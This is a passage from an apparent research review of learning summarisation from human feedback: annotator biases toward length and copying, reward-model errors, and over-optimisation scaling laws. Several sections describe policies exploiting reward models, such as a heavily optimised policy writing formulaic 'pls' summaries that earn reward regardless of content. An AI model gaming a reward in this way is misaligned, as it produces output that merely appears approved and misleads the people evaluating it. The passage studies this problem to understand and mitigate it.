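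The final evaluation is hard to interpret because the judges came from the same pool as the people who trained the policy. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous", since success in such a test shows only that the reward model and policy fit the annotators' judgements. They warned that training rewards models for exploiting quirks of the labelling process, and they printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

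### A reward tested on different people

Böhm, Gao and colleagues avoided this problem in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) by asking new people to judge the summaries. They learned a reward from ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/DM articles and used it to train two summarisers. The first only selects sentences, and five readers gave its summaries of 30 articles an average score of 2.52 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two earlier systems. The second selects sentences and then rephrases them. On 20 articles, three readers gave it 2.20 when its sentence selector was trained on the learned reward and 1.75 when the selector was trained on ROUGE.

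The new readers also answered a different question. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) collected the training ratings for *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They asked about fluency, redundancy and overall quality, and left the choice of content to future work. Böhm and colleagues told their readers to consider whether a summary included the article's most important information. An improvement that holds with new judges and a new question is less likely to be a quirk of one group, although these tests were small.

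Chaganty and colleagues also made annotators edit any summary they marked down, which significantly reduced careless work. After their own experience, Ziegler and colleagues proposed asking annotators to describe a summary's faults or suggest a correction. However, requiring more work only for low ratings gives a hurried annotator a reason to rate everything highly.

The study by Böhm and colleagues cannot show whether a learned reward leads a policy to discover copying. Their first system can only copy, and they gave it a hand-chosen bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences it selected. In their second system, the component that rephrases did not learn from the reward. The readers also never compared the results with references or lead-3. The readers' scores do give some support to the accuracy explanation. The rephrased summaries scored lower overall than the extracted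 ones, and Böhm and colleagues suspected that factual errors were the reason. In one article, the boxer Pacquiao promises to be on time after his opponent Mayweather was late, but the summary attributes the promise to Mayweather.

### How large was the annotators' error?

If we accept the OpenAI researchers' view of the references, the win rates put a lower limit on u − q. If all texts are alike and the three votes on each are independent, a 96% win rate by majority means that each annotator chose the policy's summary about 88% of the time, a lead of 2.0 in u. On CNN/DM, the same calculation gives 75% and a lead of 1.1. If the references were at least as good as the policy's summaries, the annotators' error in favour of the policy was at least as large as these leads. In the worked example, a bias of 0.3 per standard deviation of length was enough to cause trouble.

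If the references were worse than the copier's summaries, some or all of that lead was deserved. Ziegler and colleagues did not measure coverage, so we cannot tell from their data whether this was the case. They reported their own judgements only on accuracy, and by that standard the annotators were right to prefer the copier to the supervised model. ROUGE favoured the supervised model on both datasets, but it scores summaries by their overlap with the references, so flaws in the references make its scores less reliable.

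The choices also don't show whether an annotator checks for copying to save time or reads carefully and distrusts paraphrase. Both kinds of annotator pick the copied summary, so the reward model learns the same preference from each. A better test would pair a copied summary with an accurate paraphrase of the same content. Annotators who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer the copy, while those using the shortcut would still choose it.

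## OpenAI's 2020 Reddit summaries: length and over-optimisation

In OpenAI's 2019 summarisation study, annotators rewarded copied sentences, which the researchers did not want. Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix this in OpenAI's next summarisation study. They kept the basic method but supervised their annotators much more closely and used larger models. Copying did not dominate this time, but the summaries grew longer, which accounted for part of the annotators' approval. When the researchers deliberately over-optimised against one of their reward models, its scores also diverged from the annotators' choices.

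### Supervising the annotators

The 2019 study collected new labels continuously while the policy trained. In 2020 the researchers alternated between sending out large batches of comparisons and retraining on everything they had collected. They began by judging many pairs themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early annotators, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. New annotators went through paid training, where for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and usually agreed with them. They answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, and dismissed the weakest performers as the project went on. Annotators earned an hourly wage rather than a fee per comparison, so they had little to gain from judging summaries by a quick check for copying, although the speed requirement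 still gave them some reason to hurry.

Annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs of summaries from a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters. Researchers agreed with each other on 73% of these pairs, and annotators agreed with each other on 68.6%. The calculation that revealed a separate annotator standard in the 2019 data predicts that, with chance agreement now at 50%, two groups with the same standard would agree about 71% of the time. The measured 77% is higher, probably because of sampling error, so these figures are not evidence that the annotators had a standard of their own.

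However, the researchers had selected and trained annotators to agree with them, so high agreement shows that the annotators' preference u had moved towards the researchers' idea of quality. Ordinary Reddit readers might still judge the summaries differently.

Agreement also ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest ones. Taking the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. Discarding low-confidence labels, or the work of people who agreed less often, did not make the reward model more accurate. These results suggest that much of the remaining disagreement was random, which does less damage than a bias that annotators share.

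The researchers measured copying as the share of a summary's two-word sequences that also appear in the source. On Reddit posts, the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model scored 48.9%, and the policy trained from it scored 46.0%. At 1.3 billion parameters, the figure rose slightly, from 49.0% to 53.3%. Annotators still had a slight preference for copied text, choosing the summary with more of it in 58% of pairs from the 1.3B supervised model. The researchers did the same in 62% (±4 points) of their own comparisons, so by their standard this preference was not an error.

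Better supervision may not be the only reason the 2020 policies copied so little. Every one of them began from a supervised model, and the 2019 policy that began that way also copied few of its sentences from the source text. The researchers also filtered the reference summaries and used larger models in 2020, and they ran no experiment that changed only the annotators' training.

### How much of the gain came from length

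Annotators preferred the 6.7B policy's summaries to the human-written references about 70% of the time. They preferred even the 1.3B policy's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for those of a supervised model ten times its size. But the policies had learned to write summaries near the upper end of the allowed length. The researchers had restricted references to 24–48 tokens partly so that they would have enough policy summaries and references of similar length to compare fairly.

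One of the paper's examples shows why length is hard to judge. In the Reddit post, a 20-year-old asks for tips before his first date, which will be at the beach. The reference summary has 21 words, the supervised model's has 25 and the trained policy's has 28. The policy's longer summary mentions that the date is tomorrow, that the couple will cycle there, and that the writer is nervous and excited. It also ends with "Thanks!", which adds no information about the situation.

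To separate length from other qualities, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the annotators' comparisons:

log-odds that annotators prefer A to B = s_A − s_B + λ log( length of A / length of B )

Each source of summaries, such as a policy or the set of references, has its own score s, and λ measures how strongly relative length affects annotators' choices. Setting the length term to zero in the fitted model estimates how often annotators would prefer each source if the two summaries were equally long.

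Controlling for length lowers the 6.7B policy's win rate against the reference summaries by about 5 points, to about 65%. In log-odds, its lead shrinks from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounts for roughly a quarter of that lead. Length accounts for a larger share, about a third, of the policy's improvement over the supervised 6.7B model.

The adjusted figure still measures approval. Adjusting for length removes some real quality, because a longer summary can include more of the post, and the policy's largest improvement was in coverage. Annotators also gave the policy's summaries the top overall rating 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the references. The adjustment doesn't remove the effects of other features, such as tone, on approval. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that any trade-off between length and coverage within the 24–48 token range is arbitrary,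 and without settling that trade-off we can't say how much of the effect of length belongs to u − q.

A single λ is also a strong assumption, since extra length may not be worth the same in every kind of summary. The CNN/DM ratings show how much its value can vary. The last column of the table gives the slope of a straight line fitted to ratings against length within each source. The T5 model has 11 billion parameters and was trained on the editors' highlights.

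| Summaries of news articles | Average length (characters) | Average rating (1–7) | Rise in rating per 100 extra characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| 6.7B policy trained on Reddit feedback | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| T5 | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |

Lead-3's length-adjusted rating of 5.68, slightly above the references, uses lead-3's own slope (6.23 − 1.61 × 0.34). The references' slope would give 6.00, and the Reddit policy's slope would give 4.83, well below the references. Lead-3 stays ahead only if every 100 extra characters add less than about 0.43 points. T5 is better evidence that the references are weak, because its summaries are about as long as the references and still scored 0.38 points higher.

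Ratings of individual articles support the same conclusion. In one article, a Dutch firm hires pole-dancing robots to draw people to its London event. The reference summary describes the robots' car parts and camera heads but never mentions the firm or the event, and received 3 out of 7. Lead-3 mentions both and received 7. Among the comparisons the researchers checked, the reference scored much higher than lead-3 in only 7 cases, while lead-3 scored much higher in 20.

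### The reward model liked length more than the annotators did

Stiennon and colleagues tested the reward models on summaries that annotators had improved with small edits. Other annotators chose between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7B reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, according to the paper's main text. An appendix table gives 76.2% and 66.0%.

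Either way, the r − u error is 10 to 14 points. The reward model failed to predict annotators' preferences when the better summary was also shorter. It closely matched annotators on edits that lengthened a summary, preferring 89.2% of them, while annotators preferred 88.6%.

In the same table, annotators accepted lengthening edits 12 percentage points more often than shortening ones, and the reward model did so 23 points more often. As a rough estimate, about half of the reward model's preference for longer summaries matches the annotators', and training the reward model added the rest. The annotators' preference is not necessarily a mistake, because adding a missing fact may improve a summary more than removing a redundant phrase.

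Both leans also appear in ordinary comparisons, where the two summaries come from the same model.

| Source of both summaries | Annotators chose the longer | 6.7B reward model chose the longer | Annotators agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model, TL;DR | 54.4% | 54.3% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B supervised model, TL;DR | 56.9% | 60.3% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B feedback policy, TL;DR | 55.8% | 59.8% | 60.4% |
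| 6.7B supervised model, CNN/DM | 62.4% | 64.7% | 66.9% |

Annotators' preference for longer summaries on TL;DR is about as slight as in the worked example, where people chose the longer of two equally good summaries 57% of the time. The TL;DR summaries differed in quality, so some of the preference reflects better coverage.

The worked example also implied that a length bias would matter more for strong summarisers, provided that annotators' preference for length did not weaken as summaries improved. The second and third rows are a small test of that condition. Annotators agreed much less often about the trained policy's summaries, which suggests that those summaries differed less in quality, but they still chose the longer one almost as often. The comparison is imprecise because the policy's figures have standard errors of 6 points for agreement and 2 points for length.

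Other tests found errors that the annotators' preferences did not obviously explain. The 6.7B reward model scored an original summary above a version with two people's roles swapped 97% of the time. But it scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time, although the repetition adds nothing.

The researchers also added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries for posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3B reward model scored the version with the irrelevant question higher about two thirds of the time. Most of its training posts came from relationship forums, where such a question often belongs in the summary, so it seems to have learned to reward the question whatever the post was about. The 6.7B reward model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time, though it did worse than the smaller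 model on the repeated titles.

### Training past the point of agreement

Such errors matter little while a policy writes ordinary summaries. To see what happens when training exploits them, the researchers trained policies with a range of KL penalties against an earlier 1.3B reward model, which had learned from about three quarters as much data. Annotators then compared each policy's summaries with the references.

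Light training against the reward model produced summaries that annotators liked better, as the model predicted. With more training, the annotators' approval fell below the predicted level and then declined. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the annotators' preferences.

Policies trained with a weaker penalty moved much further from their starting model. Three policies trained against this reward model with β set to 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 finished 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats away. In the worked example, the KL divergence is proportional to 1/β². Scaling from the first policy's 3.8 nats, that formula predicts 7.8 and 15.2 nats for the other two. It is a fair approximation in this range, though it underestimates how much the divergence grew as β fell.

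The policy that moved furthest from its starting model ended up 250 nats away, a distance that best-of-N sampling would need about 10^109 samples per post to reach. Its summary of a post about a fridge that has been broken for a month begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", then mentions harm to the lease and ends with a plea for help. Stiennon and colleagues printed eight of the policy's summaries. All eight contain the word "pls", and six mention an attempted compromise, although the posts cover subjects as different as old scars and lost jobs.

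The researchers observed that such summaries still convey the rough gist of the post. However, the policy had learned a fixed set of phrases that earned reward almost regardless of what the post said. The pleas for help resemble the "What should I do?" error in the later 1.3B reward model and may have the same cause.

Annotators produced the approval curve in this experiment, so it measures r − u but not the annotators' own errors. The curve peaks where the reward model stopped usefully predicting what annotators preferred, and quality by an independent standard could have peaked earlier.

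For their final reward models, the researchers collected new comparisons that included summaries from policies trained against an earlier reward model. Their appendix lists about 17,600 added comparisons, nearly half of them between two summaries from the same reinforcement-learned policy. Those policies were 4 to 19 nats from their starting model. The final policies ended at 14 and 18 nats, roughly within the range where annotators had recently compared summaries. As in 2019, new labels guarded against over-optimisation but did not correct the annotators' own errors.

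### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such curves using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of annotators. They used it to label which response was better in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score. The tasks were general written instructions, not Reddit posts.

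The gold score first rose and then fell, much as the annotators' approval had. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's score set to zero, they found that these formulas fit:

- best-of-N sampling: gold score = d(α − γd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − γ log d)

(Gao and colleagues write β where these formulas have γ.) The constant α describes the gain from optimisation before the proxy's errors offset it, and γ describes how quickly those errors reduce the gain. For best-of-N, setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2γ). The gain disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/γ − 1), and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, so the decline is more gradual.

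Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinite slope.

These formulas also show that overfitting to annotators can produce a straight line on an over-optimisation curve. In the worked example, the reward model is perfect, so there is no γ term, and reward, quality and length all rise in proportion to d. Approval keeps rising, and a fixed share of the rise comes from length. A downturn in approval is a sign of a different problem, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to proxies scoring responses unlike the ones they were trained on. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so a proxy may keep rewarding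 length far beyond the point where it helps.

Larger proxies had a smaller γ, and more data also improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A 6B policy improved less than a 1.2B one because it started higher, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with about the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Policies trained with a KL penalty had the same gold score at any given distance from the starting model as policies trained without one. The penalty only made them stop moving away from that model sooner, as ending training early would have done. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

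They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels during training, as OpenAI had done for summarisation. Splitting the same total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by γd log k and leaves the α term unchanged. Four rounds would add about 1.4γd. The estimate assumes the constants stay the same from round to round.

Gao and colleagues say their study's main limitation is that it leaves out errors by annotators, who may choose responses that only appear to match what they want.

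### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on annotators' choices. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this avoids over-optimisation on TL;DR, using OpenAI's comparisons. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of the KL penalty. They also tested two closely related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively, to the same difference in implied reward. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the reference summaries.

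The win rates again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under weak penalties, the models did best after a quarter of the training data and got worse during the rest of a single pass, so stopping after one pass, the usual precaution against memorisation, would have been too late. The 1B model deteriorated soonest, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about equally well.

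A policy trained with DPO can over-optimise even though DPO trains no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues explain this with an example of three possible responses and two contradictory judgements, one preferring response 1 to response 2 and the other the reverse. If the starting model gives all three the same probability, DPO's loss is smallest when the policy gives responses 1 and 2 equal probabilities. The policy could give them half each, or it could give each a tiny probability and put nearly everything on response 3, which no annotator has seen. In summarisation, the comparisons cover a minute fraction of all possible summaries, and the loss leaves much of the policy's behaviour on the rest undetermined.

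Results on held-out comparisons did not predict the decline. Within each model size, how accurately a policy predicted annotators' preferred summaries had no clear relationship with its win rate. This confirms in practice that a test on existing summaries can miss faults in those a policy later writes.

Length was only part of the problem. Adding a length penalty when training the 2.8B model changed how win rate varied with KL divergence, but the win rate still fell, and the penalty may have made the decline worse. Rafailov and colleagues also found that length alone explained more of the variation in a policy's implied reward for smaller models and for policies that had stayed close to their starting model. They suggest that models rely more on simple features when they have limited capacity or are kept close to their starting point. If so, a strong KL penalty prevents some strange summaries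 but does not reliably protect against length bias.

The win rates are harder to interpret because GPT-4 judged the summaries, while OpenAI's annotators supplied the training labels, and GPT-4's ratings are not an agreed standard of quality. The win rates might have fallen because the policies began to write summaries that the annotators would also have rejected, or because the policies had correctly learned to produce something that the annotators liked but GPT-4 rated lower. Distinguishing between these explanations would require showing the same summaries to the annotators.

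### Recent attempts to detect and bound the problem

Researchers have since looked for ways to detect over-optimisation without new human judgements. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, argue that reward models overfit to irrelevant features such as length. Their reward model compresses each response into a representation that keeps the information useful for predicting annotators' choices and discards as much of the rest as possible. They found that responses exploiting the reward model lie far from the supervised model's responses in this representation, across 4 language models and 15 datasets.

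Miao and colleagues use the pattern as a warning sign. They measure how far each new response lies from the supervised model's responses, relative to the normal spread. If the supervised model would produce a response that far out less than 1% of the time, they count it as exploiting the reward model. The share of such responses indicates how serious the problem has become, and developers can stop training when it rises. They also penalise the distance during training, which they say restricts the policy less than the usual KL penalty.

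This approach works better for summaries like the one about the fridge than for an annotator bias. If annotators like long summaries, length helps predict their choices, so the compression tends to keep it. The change may also be too gradual to stand out. In the worked example, training raised length by 1.5 standard deviations. Even if the representation recorded nothing but length, only about one new summary in seven would cross the 1% threshold.

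*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* asks instead how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proposes that performance grows roughly in proportion to

√( min{ log M, K } )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, for best-of-N sampling and for another method of optimisation.

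While K is smaller than log M, performance grows with the square root of the KL divergence, as in the α term of Gao and colleagues' formulas. Once K exceeds log M, a larger KL budget brings no further gain. OpenAI's Reddit dataset has 64,832 comparisons, so log M is about 11 nats, somewhat less than the 14 and 18 nats of OpenAI's final policies. This doesn't show that those policies went too far, because the law holds only up to constant factors. But further progress would require far more comparisons, since doubling log M means squaring their number, from about 65,000 to about 4 billion.

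If human annotators replaced the gold model, the same law would describe how closely a policy can match their preferences, including any excessive preference for length.

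## What the released Reddit judgements reward

OpenAI released its annotators' comparisons, so other researchers could study which features the preferred summaries tended to have. In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) drew 5,000 TL;DR comparisons at random and used GPT-4 to judge whether each summary was fluent, was clear, and kept the style and purpose of the post (asking for advice, for instance). GPT-4 also split each summary into atomic content units and checked them against the post, which gave counts of invented facts and of facts irrelevant to the main point. Simple programs measured each summary's length, overlap with the post and use of unusual words, and sorted the summaries into quarters on each measure.

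This makes 37 possible features. To rank them, Hu and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model (also called Bradley–Terry–Luce), treating the features like players in a sports league. When an annotator prefers summary A to summary B, every feature that only A has scores a win over every feature that only B has, and features they share drop out. The model then finds a strength p for each feature so that

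chance that feature i beats feature j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The strengths add up to one, so an average feature has a strength of about 0.027.

Hu and colleagues ran the same analysis on two smaller sets, with 2,058 pairs from TL;DR and 1,254 from CNN/DM. Annotators had rated these summaries one at a time from 1 to 7, and Hu and colleagues paired summaries of the same text if their ratings differed. The table gives each feature's rank, with a dash where it fell outside the top ten.

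| Feature of the summary | TL;DR comparisons | TL;DR ratings | CNN/DM ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the purpose of the source | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Clear | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Matches the style of the source | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Fluent | 4 | 3 | – |
| High coverage of the source | 5 | – | 4 |
| Nothing off focus | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| No invented facts | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Longest quarter, by characters | 8 | 8 | 2 |
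| Second-longest quarter, by characters | 9 | 6 | – |
| Long runs of copied words | 10 | – | 7 |
| Second-longest quarter, by tokens | – | 4 | – |
| Longest quarter, by tokens | – | – | 1 |
| *Least favoured feature* | Many invented facts | Shortest quarter, by characters | Many off-focus facts |

In the TL;DR comparisons, matching the post's purpose has a strength of 0.074, compared with 0.038 for having no invented facts and 0.034 for being in the longest quarter by characters. Being in the shortest quarter has a strength of 0.014, and having many invented facts has a strength of 0.007. By the formula, a summary in the longest quarter would beat one in the shortest 71% of the time, and a summary with no invented facts would beat one with many 85% of the time. The two longest quarters have almost the same strength, so annotators seem to have disliked short summaries more than they liked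 very long ones.

Length matters more for news summaries, where the longest quarter would beat the shortest quarter 94% of the time. However, the news summaries came from very different systems. In OpenAI's ratings, the shortest on average came from models trained only on Reddit posts, and the longest were lead-3. Some of the apparent preference for length may therefore be a preference for one system over another.

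Hu and colleagues write that the annotators' instructions did not explicitly mention style, but OpenAI's six criteria included both purpose and style. Annotators who rewarded these were doing what OpenAI had asked, so the top of the ranking is not in itself a sign of bias. The order gives more reason to suspect bias, because OpenAI listed accuracy third and style last, while in the TL;DR comparisons style came third and freedom from invented facts seventh. If the ranking is right, and OpenAI's list is the standard for q, annotators gave too much weight to style and too little to accuracy.

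### How far to trust the ranking

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that crediting every feature of the winning summary is a strong assumption. One of their example pairs is about a computer science graduate who cannot find a job. One summary has seven unique features and the other has eight, so a single choice counts as 56 matches between features. The annotator may have had one reason for that choice, but the analysis gives equal credit to all seven or eight of the winning summary's unique features.

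This matters because the features are correlated. Short summaries, for example, tend to cover little of the post. Suppose annotators care only about coverage and choose at random when two summaries cover a post equally well. If the longer summary covers more in 60% of pairs, less in 10% and the same in 30%, it will win 75% of the time, and length will look like something annotators want. Hu and colleagues tested their method by adding meaningless random features, none of which ranked near the top or bottom. That shows the method rarely mistakes noise for a preference, but random features aren't correlated with anything annotators care about, so the test doesn't address this problem. A regression on all the features at once could separate the effect of length from that of coverage, using the pairs where the longer summary doesn't cover more.

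GPT-4's descriptions also contain errors. In a manual check of 50 summaries, it extracted the facts correctly from 43 (86%). It was 89% accurate at detecting invented facts and 83% accurate at judging whether a fact was relevant to the post's main point. Informal writing caused most of the extraction errors. For example, GPT-4 found no fact in "What do?", a Reddit user's way of asking for advice.

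These errors probably make accuracy look less important than it was. If GPT-4 judges each fact correctly 89% of the time, independently of the others, it will judge every fact correctly in only 63% of summaries with four facts. Some accurate summaries are then labelled inaccurate and vice versa, which makes the measured strengths of the two features more similar. A summary without invented facts may also have been compared with one that had a single trivial invention, and having a single invented fact was among neither the most nor the least favoured features.

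The reported checks did not cover purpose, clarity, style or fluency, which took the first four places. GPT-4's answers to these broad questions may partly reflect how good the summary is in other ways. If GPT-4 tends to call a summary clear because it is good in general, clarity will rank high even if annotators paid no special attention to it. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 simply to pick the better summary, it matched the annotators on 73% of pairs, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. The match was 61% when the annotator thought one summary was "possibly" better and 81% when the annotator thought it was "definitely" better.

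The exact rankings deserve little weight. The sixth and seventh features differ in strength by only 0.0001. Being in the longest quarter of summaries by characters ranked eighth in the TL;DR comparisons, while being in the longest quarter by tokens missed the top ten, although the two measure nearly the same thing. The broad pattern is more reliable, because purpose and clarity ranked highest in both TL;DR sets, and short summaries and those with several invented facts did badly in all three sets.

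### Pairs that divide annotators

Hu and colleagues counted narrow and clear preferences equally. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) examines the difference between them. In one of OpenAI's comparisons, 22 annotators split 11–11 over two summaries of a post. In another, all 22 chose the same summary. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on how much two summaries differ in quality, so a reward model trained only on unanimous pairs would learn only easy distinctions.

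They took comparisons that more than one annotator had judged and built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced spread of agreement, and one chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The balanced set produced the most accurate model, and the low-agreement set produced clearly the least accurate. The second result is unsurprising because when annotators are evenly divided on a pair, the recorded preference is close to random.

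Gooding and Mansoor also tested the four models against a standard that OpenAI's annotators did not set, by comparing the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries from a collection called SummEval. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means a model ranked the summaries in the same order as the experts and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated.

| Reward model's training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
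|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| *ROUGE-1, for comparison* | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The annotators' choices evidently contained a good deal of information about what experts consider good quality. Although the models had learned from Reddit posts and the experts had rated news, three of the four models matched the expert ratings better than ROUGE-1 did, with one exception (the balanced set on factual consistency).

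Gooding and Mansoor also conclude that models learn different aspects of quality from judgements with different levels of agreement, but the evidence for this is weaker. They note that the random sample had nearly the same mix of agreement as the balanced set, yet the two models' correlations with factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35. They trained only one model on each set, so a gap this large between such similar sets suggests that chance played a large part.

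Finally, Gooding and Mansoor used each reward model to train a small summariser. The balanced set led to the highest ROUGE scores before the summariser began to overfit, and the low-agreement set led to the lowest. The high-agreement set did not improve two of the three ROUGE measures, and Gooding and Mansoor see a risk that models learn superficial features from such pairs. But nobody compared these summaries by reading them, and ROUGE is an unreliable measure of summary quality for models trained on feedback.

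In the worked example, annotators choose mostly by length when two summaries are about equally good. If real annotators do the same, a reward model trained on pairs that divided annotators should give length a larger share of its reward, even if it predicts choices poorly overall. Gooding and Mansoor could have tested this with the four training sets, but they did not report how length affected the reward in any of their models.

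### Do individual annotators have different tastes?

Annotators can disagree because some are careless or because they want different things. Liu and colleagues describe models for both cases. In one kind, all annotators share a single underlying ranking, and each has a reliability parameter that makes a careless person's choices closer to random. Another kind learns a separate reward for each person or group. Each annotator in OpenAI's data has an anonymous number, so researchers have been able to try the second kind on TL;DR.

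Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, trained a reward model with a learned profile for each of the ten most active annotators. It predicted those annotators' choices 61.7% of the time, against 60.3% for an ordinary reward model. For annotators who were not in the training data, it used a generic profile and was right 60.7% of the time, against 59.2% for the ordinary model. The gain was about the same for both groups, so it is not evidence that the model had learned anyone's personal taste. When the model was trained on the individual profiles without also fitting the generic one, its accuracy fell below that of the ordinary model.

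Li and colleagues also replaced the real choices with simulated ones, in which seven of the ten annotators preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. Standard DPO learned a single preference for length, so it predicted 75% of the majority's choices but only 25% of the minority's. DPO with individual profiles predicted 89% and 94%, respectively. Profiles raised accuracy over all ten annotators by 32 points on the simulated choices, but by less than one point on the real ones. The training settings differed and real choices are much noisier than simulated ones, but the profiles should have helped more with the real choices if the ten annotators had held sharply opposed views on length.

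Other studies find that annotators' tastes on TL;DR differ, without saying how. The best evidence among them comes from *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024), which used 5,373 comparisons from each of the five most active annotators. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, separate rewards for each annotator, or for each of two groups of annotators, predicted choices better than a pooled reward, and the difference was statistically significant.

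Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 annotators into two groups by the similarity of their learned profiles. The groups' reward models were right 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model and 50% for guessing. The similarities may be due to chance. The 21 annotators form 210 pairs, and when each profile consisted of eight numbers, the most similar pair scored 0.80, where 1 means identical in direction. Among 210 pairs of random eight-number profiles, we would expect about one to be that similar.

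None of these studies measured how much individual annotators really differed in their preference for length. Such differences would affect how much training amplifies the bias. Suppose all annotators choose the longer of two equally good summaries 57% of the time. At β = 0.2, full optimisation would multiply the odds of writing the longer one by about 4. If 30% of the choices instead came from people who chose the shorter one 57% of the time, the pooled rate for the longer one would be 52.8% and the odds would rise by a factor of about 1.75. The pooled rate may also depend on a few people. In the data that Li and colleagues used, the ten most active annotators made about 23,300 comparisons in total, and the next thirty made about 14,800.

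Even a clear difference between two annotators' choices would need further checking. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that before developers fit a reward model to each person, they should check whether that person's preference is stable, for example by showing the same pair again in a later session. They also point out that consistent annotators may understand the question differently. If one takes a good summary to be a complete one and another takes it to be a brief one, clearer instructions would be a better remedy than separate reward models.

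### From choices to training

A feature's place in Hu and colleagues' ranking also says little about how much training will change it, because that depends on how much the starting model's summaries vary. Under a strong KL penalty, the change is roughly Cov(f, r)/β, and for a feature that a summary either has or lacks, the covariance is

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it)

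where p is the share of the starting model's summaries that have it. Suppose 95% of them already match the purpose of the post, while half are longer than some threshold. Then p(1 − p) is 0.0475 for purpose and 0.25 for length. If both features earned the same extra reward, training would increase the share of long summaries about five times as much. Annotators could therefore care far more about purpose than about length, and the most visible result of training on their choices could still be longer summaries.

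The reward model's own bias towards longer summaries would add to the effect. The released choices can't show whether annotators prefer length itself or only the extra coverage that comes with it. Testing this would require pairs of summaries with the same content but different lengths.

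## Annotators who scored summaries without the article

One way to measure an input-agnostic preference is to have people rate news summaries without seeing the articles. They can't check accuracy or coverage, so their ratings reflect only how the text reads. Yixin Liu, Alexander Fabbri and colleagues tried this in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, which introduced a collection of human ratings called RoSE. They averaged the ratings for each of 12 summarisers, and the averages from people who had not seen the articles closely tracked those from people who had. Liu and colleagues warned that models trained on human feedback may overfit to such preferences.

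### Four ways to score a summary

The RoSE researchers took 100 articles from the CNN/DM test set, with a summary of each from all 12 systems. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a qualification test scored every summary from 1 to 5 in three ways, with three scores per summary each time:

- without the article, imagining the text as a summary of a longer news story and saying how good it seemed (the researchers call this protocol "Prior")
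- with the article, judging whether the summary contained all of the important points and only those
- against the reference summary, judging whether the two contained similar information, whatever the wording

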